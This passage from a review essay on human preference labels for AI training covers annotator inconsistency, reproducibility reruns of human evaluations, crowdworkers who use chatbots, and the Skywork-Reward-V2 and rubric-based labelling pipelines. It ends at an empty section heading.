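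The limits of the scale can also make harsh annotators look consistent. For example, two people might rank six requests in the same order and never change their minds, but one scores everything 30 points higher, capped at 100.

| | Scores in a dangerous theme | Other scores | Variance in the theme | Variance of all six | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 50, 70, 90 | 10, 20, 30 | 400 | 950 | 0.42 |
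| Harsh annotator | 80, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60 | 133 | 657 | 0.20 |

The harsh annotator seems twice as consistent because two scores are at the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's baseline corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for people whose scores bunch at the top only in some themes. The paper doesn't check for this separately, so this ceiling effect could explain at least part of the correlation.

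Another of its analyses suggests that the ratio depends more on the requests than on the annotators. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of its variation. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably conclude that a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent annotators by their background.

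PluriHarms also tested how small panels judge whether a request is harmful. It repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The main text reports that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment for 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 judgments, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. If the test covered all 150 requests, 17 reversals would be 11.3% and the combined 28 would be 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine both.

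Some reversals were almost inevitable because the half of the annotators who remained scored requests 13 points higher than the half who were removed, and PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline cases. Nearly two-thirds of its requests come from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. The reversals show that the choice of which annotators to remove can change the judgments, but not that the new judgments are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way would improve a reward model.

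PluriHarms also contains evidence that people's judgments are far from random. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an annotator's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it had seen only the group's average scores. Some of the improvement may come from learning how harshly a person scores in general, but the scores would have helped little if they had no connection with the person's views.

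### Asking people to choose again

A choice between two responses may be more stable than a score, because an annotator who marks everything 10 points lower on a bad day still prefers the same response. Showing annotators the same pair again would test this most directly.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a test of whether people make the same choice when asked again. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

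| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Leaving ties aside, someone who picked their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. That is a lot of instability for people judging answers to their own questions, especially as the researchers had selected pairs with large differences. But the remaining 32% were not all reversals, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same, as they did 18% of the time in the main study. At that rate, people who answered at random would have repeated their choice about 41% of the time, not 50%.

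The sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The difference between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which left 291 pairs. OpenAI had found in 2020 that keeping the labels annotators were unsure about improved a reward model, so it isn't obvious that dropping the slight preferences was a good choice.

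*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher stability on a different task. Eight people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, without saying which was better. Each person saw three pairs again later in the same session, with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

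The two studies' results are more similar than they first appear. People repeated their exact overall rating 67% of the time, almost the same rate as in the October study, although matching one of five ratings is harder than picking the same side. The high stability depends on counting ratings one point apart as a match. By that standard, different people also agreed with each other 78% to 84% of the time, so people were more consistent with themselves than with each other, but not by a huge margin.

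Qiu and colleagues also gave their annotators an easier test of consistency. Annotators might have remembered a pair from earlier in the session, even though at least 12 other items separated the two ratings, and judging similarity is less personal than choosing a favorite. None of the 24 repeated ratings changed by a large amount, but with so few repeats, the true rate of large changes could still be as high as about 12%.

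Changing the instructions seems to have a modest effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators agreed that the task was the same. Its own test with ten professional annotators was consistent with this.

### Inattention, noise and the authors' replies

A simpler explanation for inconsistent answers is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. They add that the problem varies with content and wording, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. Their argument is plausible, but attention may also vary with content. Technical requests about reactors are harder to read than questions about Goldman Sachs, and a person who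 scores almost identical requests 100 and 0 may have misread one of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that treating label noise statistically is not enough, because the four kinds of answer need different treatment. They acknowledge that a reward model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator or allow some items to be harder than others, but a better noise model can't repair a badly worded question. They also argue that standard models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward permissiveness.

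The point about direction is weaker for preference labels than for harm scores. An annotator who scores everything 13 points higher raises both responses' scores equally, so their choice between the two doesn't change. A model of harm scores can also give each annotator their own average. The stronger reply is that most datasets have only one answer per person and item, and no statistical model can determine from a single answer whether the person would give it again.

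Non-attitudes may also do less damage than the paper suggests. If annotators have no preference between two greetings and pick at random, their labels will split about evenly, and a reward model trained on enough of them will correctly score the greetings equally. The developer will still have paid for labels that taught the model very little. Random answers are a larger problem when each item has only one label, since the model may learn a preference that the annotator doesn't have.

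### Repeated items, reworded items and reversed order

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three checks that developers can add to ordinary labelling work. Repeating an item tests whether an annotator's answer stays the same over time. Rewording it tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. Showing the same two responses in the opposite order reveals annotators who favor a position or settle for the first acceptable response. The paper groups these checks into three levels of effort.

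| Level | What the developer does | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeats 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between | 5% to 10% |
| Targeted | Also prepares two wordings for 10% to 15% of items | 15% to 25% |
| Research | Repeats 20% to 30% of items after one or two weeks, shows people both wordings, varies the order, compares groups and interviews annotators | At least 50% |

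Their main answer to the objection about cost is that even the light version is useful. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Each annotator repeats 100 items, which gives a fairly precise estimate of that annotator's consistency.

This works less well on a crowdwork platform, where someone might label only 100 items. Repeating 5% of them gives five repeats, far below the 15 to 20 per person that the paper recommends. Twenty repeats would raise the cost by 20%, and the estimate would still be imprecise. A person who gives the same answer 16 times out of 20 could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With small workloads, it makes more sense to pool the repeats and estimate the consistency of the whole dataset than to dismiss individuals.

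The estimate for rewording also looks too low. The paper suggests that writing 1,000 pairs of equivalent items might take two to four hours of skilled work, which is 7 to 14 seconds per pair. Each pair needs careful checking, because two wordings can easily differ in more than style, as the reactor requests did.

Rewording items is most informative when items are also repeated exactly. If annotators repeat their choice 80% of the time when the wording stays the same and 78% when it changes, the wording hardly matters. If the second figure is 60%, it matters a great deal. PluriHarms could provide only the figure for changed wording, and the October study only the figure for identical wording.

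Developers can use the results to revise confusing items, remove unreliable labels or give them less weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. They warn that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass every check, because they will make the same choice a week later, with new wording and with the responses in reverse order.

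## Repeating human studies in other laboratories, and crowdworkers who use AI

Other laboratories may be unable to repeat a study even when its annotators pass every consistency check. ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in many countries, tested how often laboratories could repeat each other's human evaluations of language systems. Much of its work appeared through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which teams reran published evaluations and compared their results with the originals.

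None of these reruns involved an RLHF training set. In an evaluation, people judge the outputs of finished systems, and the results are a few averages, such as each system's mean score. A preference dataset provides thousands of individual labels for training. Averages are easier to reproduce because individual mistakes partly cancel, so a successful rerun doesn't show that a second team would collect the same labels or train a similar model. But people do much the same work in both cases, and a second team needs the same information about how the first team organized it.

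### How few studies could be repeated

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the project's first step, a search for suitable experiments. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They excluded 61, including papers that only discussed evaluation, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in evaluator payments.

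Of the remaining 116 papers, fewer than 5% contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the work. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, the kind of people who took part in 37, and the number of judgments they made in 15.

The team then wrote to the authors of all 116 papers. Authors of 45 replied, and 20 sent enough material for a closer look. After more rounds of questions, the team had complete information for 15 papers, or 13%. When authors replied but couldn't help, the usual reason was that a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies couldn't share information for business reasons. (The authors who never replied may have had the information, so 13% measures what an outsider could obtain rather than what existed.)

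From these papers, the team picked six experiments to repeat and found errors, bugs or design flaws in five of them. Belz and colleagues didn't name the papers, to protect the researchers' reputations. They doubted that some of the experiments were worth repeating. They gave up on exact copies and decided to correct and standardize each experiment before two laboratories ran it. When a detail was missing, they agreed on a reasonable substitute for both laboratories to use. This is a looser test than exact repetition but probably a more useful one, because a finding that depends on an unrecorded detail has little value.

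### The 2025 results

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight reruns of six experiments. Each rerun repeated one question on one dataset. The laboratories worked from the organizers' materials and did not contact the original authors or each other.

To measure how far scores moved, the organizers used CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. It divides the standard deviation of a system's scores across studies by their mean, after shifting the scale to start at zero. For two studies with shifted scores $a$ and $b$, the result is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average:

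$$\text{CV*} \approx 100 \times \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

For example, one system scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the rerun. Because the scale starts at 1, we subtract 1 from each score to get 3.71 and 2.85. The difference is 0.86, the average is 3.28 and CV* is 26. The organizers call a CV* up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They also counted how many pairs of systems kept the same order in the rerun.

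| What people judged | Evaluators in the rerun | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Better of two summaries of medical papers, first rerun | 4 | 43.5 | 1 of 1 |
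| The same, second rerun | 4 | 23.3 | 0 of 1 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning, first rerun | 120 | 4.8 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, second rerun | 120 | 5.1 | 6 of 6 |

Five of the eight reruns ranked all the systems in the same order as the original studies. In the readability study, the new evaluators scored every system between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower but ranked them in the same order. A shift like that would affect a dataset of choices much less than a dataset of scores, which it would make unreliable.

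In the study of scientific definitions, the original evaluators found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions. The new evaluators found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared. When the study of rewritten sentences was repeated, the system that had originally scored highest came last.

CV* depends on how researchers code the answers. If a system wins 10% of comparisons in one study and 15% in another, CV* is 40. If the researchers report losses instead, the figures are 90% and 85%, and CV* is 6. This partly explains the very low value for the study of four summaries. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and 1 is added to each before CV* is calculated, so a score near 0 becomes a score near 1, and small changes between studies are small relative to it.

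Where reruns conflicted with the original or with each other, the organizers had language models do the evaluators' task. On the scientific definitions, the models ranked the systems as the original evaluators had. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is closer to the truth. Using models this way is reasonable for a factual question but would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about taste. Even on factual questions, people and models can share a misconception.

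The organizers also looked for patterns across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025. Scores changed less in studies with more evaluators. There was little sign that either comparing outputs or rating them separately is more reproducible. The median CV* was about 20 for comparisons and 18 for ratings. The average was 16 for comparisons, the format usually preferred, and 23 for ratings, but two very poor results account for that gap.

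### MemSum against NeuSum

The two reruns of the medical summary study produced different winners. Judges in the study chose the better of two outputs, which is also what preference labels record. The original 2022 study compared a new summarizer, MemSum, with an older one, NeuSum. Each built a summary by picking seven sentences from a medical research paper. Four computer science students judged summaries of 63 papers, with one judgment per paper. The two summaries were identical for three papers, and the students preferred MemSum's summary for 36 of the other 60.

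*ReproHum #0729-04* (Junker, 2025) describes the second rerun, at Bielefeld University. Four students of computational linguistics and related fields compared the same summaries in a copy of the original interface, and this time each student judged every pair. The students preferred MemSum in 32, 27, 29 and 28 of the 60 pairs, or 48% overall. Three of the four favored NeuSum, all by small margins.

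The original result was weak even before this apparent failure to replicate it. A win in 36 of 60 comparisons isn't statistically significant, as the original paper acknowledged. The difference between 60% and 48% is less than two standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. If people really preferred MemSum 55% of the time, it would fail to come out ahead in about a quarter of studies with 60 pairs.

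The students also found the task hard, and agreement among the four was low (kappa = 0.17). More than half of the pairs had at least five of their seven sentences in common, and the texts were full of medical terms that the students had no training in. They mentioned both problems afterwards.

Junker lists several differences from the original study that may have affected the results. According to the original paper, evaluators could skip a pair when they couldn't decide, but the published software didn't allow this, so the Bielefeld students had to choose every time. This probably produced more arbitrary answers. The original evaluators also rated coverage and redundancy, which may have influenced what they took "overall quality" to mean.

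The first rerun, at Dublin City University, again put MemSum ahead, with an average rank of 1.27 against 1.33. A rank of 1 is best, and two identical summaries both receive it. These averages are much lower than the original 1.38 and 1.57, which suggests that many more pairs were tied. Because its averages changed so much, this rerun has a worse CV* than the other one, even though it confirmed the original winner and the other reversed it. Either rerun could therefore be described as more successful, depending on which measure of reproducibility a team reports.

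The paraphrase experiment also asked people to choose between two outputs, and both of its reruns matched the original closely. The best system won about 79% of its comparisons in all three studies. Steen and Markert (2025), who carried out one of the reruns, attribute the close match to extra material from the original authors, but warn that the task may have been much easier than comparable ones. Collecting RLHF preference labels is similar to the paraphrase task when a strong model is compared with a weak one. Labeling on-policy data, where both responses often come from the same model, is more like judging the medical summaries.

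The ReproNLP reports leave out the measure that would be most relevant to preference data, which is how often the original and new evaluators gave the same label to the same item. The organizers planned to calculate this but couldn't for the 2025 studies, because most had no results of this type and the organizers lacked some of the original labels for the others.

### What a second team needs

A laboratory that wanted to collect a preference dataset again would need at least the following.

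| What it needs | Why it matters | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Annotators must judge the same pairs | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include them; most InstructGPT prompts came from customers and stayed private |
| The version of the model that wrote the responses | The team may need new pairs of the same kind | Companies retire old versions, including those behind AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators |
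| Instructions | They decide what "better" means | OpenAI published InstructGPT's instructions for evaluation, which differed from those for training labels |
| Screening and training | They decide whose judgment counts | AlpacaFarm's paper describes its 25-question test; OpenAI's conversations with its annotators are mostly unpublished |
| Interface | A tie or skip button changes the answers | MemSum's published software lacked the skip function |
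| Pay | It affects who takes the job and how fast they work | The original MemSum evaluators' pay is unknown |
| Individual labels | They allow a comparison item by item | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 provide them |

A team that has a study's prompts, responses and individual labels can show the same pairs to new annotators and compare the votes. Without the original instructions, though, it won't know whether a difference comes from the annotators or from what they were asked. It also can't easily guess how much a change of interface matters, because, as Lambert notes, researchers have hardly studied the effects of small changes.

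According to Lambert, as of 2026 no public dataset includes all the human preference data behind an open model and explains how it was collected. Public datasets therefore allow a partial rerun at best. The largest recent ones released for models are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

Xu and colleagues report that developers of major models almost entirely stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. They cite *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which reviewed public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Because the review covers only what companies published, it can't show whether they also stopped keeping records. Either way, an outside team that gets different labels can't tell whether its annotators differ from the original ones in background or training.

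### A workforce with chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic collected the labels for their early projects before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A team repeating that work today, even with complete instructions and the same task, pay and platform, would be hiring annotators who can ask a chatbot for the answer.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how many crowdworkers used AI for their tasks in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. To identify the AI-written ones, they trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries by human workers from an older study.

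The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) when the researchers required a probability of 98%. The often quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects only this choice of cutoff. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, sometimes from the abstract. The classifier labelled the five summaries without pasted text as human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because five correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Its 99% accuracy on test summaries is better evidence. The researchers chose the task partly because it was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate may be too high for other kinds of work. The estimate is also more than three years old, and the models and people's habits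 have changed since.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdworkers to collect written answers, 44 had seen what they believed was AI-generated text. The share of workers who use AI could be higher or lower than 44%, because a researcher could answer yes after a single case and many cases go unnoticed. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen such text, perhaps because they had run more studies.

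The 44 researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast work to spot AI use, and only five used automatic detectors. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data and treated them like any others. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### When the answer is only a click

Both studies concern written text, and preference labelling differs in ways that could raise or lower the use of AI. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators gain less from using a chatbot, especially if they have to copy a prompt and two long responses into it. But a choice copied from a chatbot contains no telltale phrases, so speed is the only one of the main signs of AI use that researchers can still look for.

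Copied labels can also make a dataset look better. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, a language model always picks A, and a third of annotators copy the model. The share of votes for A rises to 73%, and the agreement rate between two annotators rises from 52% to 61%. The gap a reward model learns between the two responses' scores grows from 0.4 to 1.0. A second team with these labels might conclude that its annotators were more careful than the first team's, when some of the labels it paid people for came from a language model.

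Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect crowdworkers who use AI in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Their method doesn't require known correct answers. The developer has a language model label the same pairs, groups the pairs by the model's answer, and checks whether, within each group, an annotator's choices are still related to other annotators' choices.

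Suppose that, among pairs on which the model prefers A, people choose A 70% of the time and two careful annotators agree with each other 70% of the time. If one annotator's answer to one pair is compared with the other's answer to a different pair, they agree 58% of the time, because both often choose A. The difference of 12 percentage points reflects something that both annotators saw in the responses and that the model's label did not capture. An annotator who copies the model always chooses A, and so agrees with the other annotator 70% of the time whether or not the pairs match. The difference is then zero, as it is for someone who clicks at random.

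Ordinary agreement checks can miss annotators who copy an AI's labels. In the MultiPref preference data that the researchers examined, GPT-4's labels had a stronger statistical relationship with a person's labels than two experts' labels had with each other. A developer who kept the annotators with the highest agreement rates might therefore favor those who copied GPT-4.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of MultiPref's annotators with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The method separated cheaters from the original annotators with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods. It was also more consistent across trials. In the worst tenth, its AUROC was at most 0.77, while the other methods fell to between 0.40 and 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing.

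An AUROC of 0.85 is useful for judging a whole dataset but risky for dismissing individuals. Suppose 10% of annotators cheat and the scores follow bell curves. If the developer removes the most suspicious 10%, slightly more than half of the people removed will be honest. Honest annotators are at particular risk if they have unusual tastes, because their choices have less in common with other people's, or if their opinions happen to match the model's.

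The method works best when the developer checks against the same model that the cheaters use, which is hard to guess when annotators have many to choose from. It also assumes that cheaters simply copy the model's choices. An annotator who reads both responses, asks a chatbot for its opinion and sometimes changes their mind would be much harder to detect. Because the cheaters were simulated, the study doesn't show how many real annotators copy their choices, and this can't be inferred from the figures for written summaries.

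### Datasheets and preregistration

Researchers can prevent some of these problems by recording more about a study, and recording it earlier. Before each rerun, the ReproHum teams filled in a Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form that covers details such as the number of evaluators, the possible answers, and whether people judged each output alone or against others. The organizers later used these entries to look for features that made experiments easier to reproduce.

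A datasheet for preference labels could record most of what is in the table above with little work, as long as someone fills it in while the information is fresh. It would have helped the researchers who replied to Belz and colleagues but couldn't provide the details, usually because nobody had kept the files. A datasheet doesn't make a retired model available again or allow a team to release data that a contract keeps private. It also doesn't affect the quality of the labels. If a bug showed annotators the responses in the wrong order, the datasheet would describe the intended order, and the next team might copy the description without learning about the bug.

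To limit the decisions they make after seeing the data, researchers can preregister a study by posting a time-stamped plan that states what they expect to find, how many observations they will collect, how they will analyze them and which they will exclude. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue that language researchers should adopt the practice. They found only four papers in their field that mentioned it.

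For preference labels, the rule about exclusions is probably the most valuable part. AlpacaFarm dropped an annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only half the time, and the PluriHarms analysis showed that removing certain annotators can reverse a panel's judgments. A rule set in advance would at least show that the researchers hadn't chosen whom to remove by looking at the results. The same applies to annotators they suspect of using AI, since the evidence is usually uncertain and it is tempting to doubt the people whose answers are inconvenient.

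A fixed plan suits an experiment better than a six-week labelling contract, in which the developer expects to revise the instructions as problems appear. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that plans change and ask only that researchers report each change and the reason for it. For building datasets, they suggest borrowing questions from qualitative research, where some researchers update their plans throughout the project. A second team could use a dated record of changes to the instructions to see which version applied to each label.

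Preregistration also relies on honesty. Researchers can register several plans and reveal only the one that worked, or register a study they have already run. A plan may also be too vague to rule anything out, and registering a badly designed study does not fix it. A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. Reviewers could then catch a missing skip button or an ambiguous instruction while it is still easy to fix, and the journal would publish the result whether or not the new labels matched the old ones.

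## Combining a few human labels with AI labels: Skywork-Reward-V2 and written rubrics

Better records make human labels easier to repeat but not cheaper. Some developers collect a small set of carefully checked human labels and use it to guide AI models that label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which the company Skywork AI published in July 2025, used this approach. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models on those. Humans checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

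The real number was probably much lower. The annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. On that estimate, the final dataset had more than 200 pairs for every one that humans checked.

### How the pipeline works

The pairs already had labels, and more than 99% of the pairs included text written by AI models. The researchers therefore mainly had to decide which labels to trust.

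1. AI models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, and what a good response needs, and they write a short labelling guideline for that pair.
2. Annotators check a small share of the pairs with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They may also consult AI assistants, but must make the final decision themselves. They discard pairs they can't decide on.
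3. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-checked ones. For each mistake, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a correct prediction they retrieve fewer, such as four if the reward model gave the right answer a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%.
4. Several AI models label the retrieved pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples. Each model answers more than once, and the researchers combine all the answers into one label.
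5. The team repeats this process eight times, which covers about a million pairs.
6. For the tens of millions that remain, the researchers train a second reward model on human-checked labels alone. They keep an existing label only if this model agrees with it and either the first reward model or the AI annotators do too.

Even the human labels involved a lot of AI. For many objective pairs, AI models had judged each response correct or incorrect before an annotator read it. The researchers still call these labels human annotation because a person made the final choice.

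### Agreement with the human reference

The researchers relabelled the human-checked pairs by four methods and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

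On subjective pairs, AI models given examples matched the reference labels more often than people without AI tools did. But those labels don't record independent human preferences. The original annotators used AI assistants and AI-written guidelines, which favors methods that had the same help. The examples also came from the reference set, so the AI models could learn those annotators' habits as well as their standards.

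The researchers also had people review a sample of the final filter's decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When the filter used two of the company's older reward models instead, agreement was 71% and 60%. The pipeline improved the filter, but if the sample is representative, people would still reject about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

### What human checking added

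In the first round, filtering new pairs with AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Human filtering brought the largest gain, 2.3 points, and adding similar human-checked examples to the AI models' prompts brought 0.9. By the eighth round, the reward model scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. The researchers then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance but only to 74.5 without it, which suggests that human guidance made the pipeline much better at recognizing wrong labels.

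Human labels added 3.2 points when annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, compared with 1.1 when they had only AI-written guidelines. Labels from annotators without guidance added 0.4 points, which could be noise because the researchers used a different set of pairs for each condition, and these sets differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. On this evidence, neither people nor AI models added much when unaided.

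The AI result may already be out of date. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers added stronger ones later. A single judge combining all their AI annotators averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as their main reward model. Filtering with that judge from the start might have added much more than 0.1 points.

Most of the benchmarks also have labels that AI models or programs produced. One exception uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The main reward model correctly predicted 77.3% of these votes, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o, so the improvement wasn't limited to matching other AI models.

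### Opposite preferences and superficial cues

In early experiments, the researchers noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. This could happen if, for example, half the labels favor detailed answers and half favor brief ones. Learning either preference wouldn't reduce a reward model's loss. But if answers with bullet points happen to be chosen over answers without them 55% of the time, the model can reduce its loss slightly by scoring bulleted answers 0.2 points higher, even if nobody cares about bullets.

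The problem shrank when the researchers began by writing down what each pair's label was meant to reward. A label for brevity and a label for detail no longer conflict if each comes with its own description. The researchers give no figures for these findings, which they left out of the main paper because they hadn't studied them enough.

In the main pipeline, the researchers mostly avoided such conflicts by having annotators work on objective, uncontroversial pairs first. The final filter treats a minority preference as an error and may even reverse the label. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

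### Writing down what a good answer needs

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and a weighted average gives the total:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion and $v_k$ is the answer's score on it, from 0 to 1. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used rubrics of this kind for long research reports. One of their prompts asks which real cat breed inspired the Cheshire Cat, and which eye color goes with each of the breed's coats. A rubric for it might look like this:

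| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the breed and gives evidence | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Matches eye colors to coats | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Avoids repetition | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Report B wins narrowly. If the rubric's author gave eye colors a weight of 2 instead of 4, report A would win by 0.79 to 0.71. A rubric shows the reasons for a label, but someone still has to choose the weights.

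Experts can write good rubrics, but having them do so for every prompt is expensive. Lv and colleagues instead collected ordinary preference labels and trained a model to write rubrics that reproduce them. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts on each pair. The model's reward was +1 if its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report first and −1 if it didn't, plus terms for the rubric's format and another AI model's rating of its quality.

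On pairs held back for testing, the trained model's rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5's rubrics. A general rubric used for every prompt matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. The test had fewer than 600 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs (kappa = 0.428). Lv and colleagues call this a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels, and conclude that their model has closed most of the gap to it. But the test labels are majority votes, which are easier to predict than one expert's choice. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. If every pair were equally hard, this would mean that each expert picked the more popular report 83% of the time, and a perfect model could match the majority on 92% of pairs. If all the disagreement came from pairs where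 experts were effectively choosing at random, the limit would be about 72%. The true limit is somewhere between these two figures, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

The rubrics were also useful for training. A research agent that learned from the trained model's rubrics scored 49.3 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 43.4 for one that learned from GPT-5's. AI judges gave these scores, so the scores don't show how much better people would find the reports.

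### Keeping only the pairs on which people and AI agree

Huang, Zhou and colleagues used rubrics to build *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (October 2026), a test of reward models for Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers. For most tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored responses from about 30 models. The researchers paired responses whose scores clearly differed and had one of five law students check each pair. They kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic label.

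The filter keeps only pairs on which the automatic and human labels agree. It also raises agreement between people, without making anyone a better judge, because it removes some of the close pairs. Suppose half the candidate pairs have an obvious winner and the other half are so close that students and the AI scorer pick at random. Two students will agree on 75% of the candidates. The filter keeps all the obvious pairs and half of the close ones, so two students will agree on 83% of the remaining pairs.

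In a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, students agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If those pairs came from the filtered set, the students would have agreed less often on the original candidates. Such filtering suits a benchmark, as it did for Multimodal RewardBench, but it removes cases in which lawyers would consistently reject the AI scorer's choice, so the filtered data can't be used to find them.

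For writing tasks, such as drafting an indictment, Huang and colleagues also showed students the AI scorer's reasons. In the double-blind check, students agreed on 96% of writing pairs but only 65% of pairs that involved legal analysis. These figures come from very few pairs. Drafting probably leaves more room for taste than legal analysis does, so the students may have agreed more on writing partly because they had read the same explanation.

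The study also tested whether AI judges do better if they write their own rubric first. Four of the five models changed by less than 1.5 points, and the fifth, Kimi K2.5, got nine points worse. Showing the judges a reference answer improved all five, by 3 to 8 points. Together with the results from Lv and colleagues, this suggests that rubrics help when they contain information the judge lacks, such as a correct answer or what experts tend to prefer.

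### Can another team get the same AI labels?

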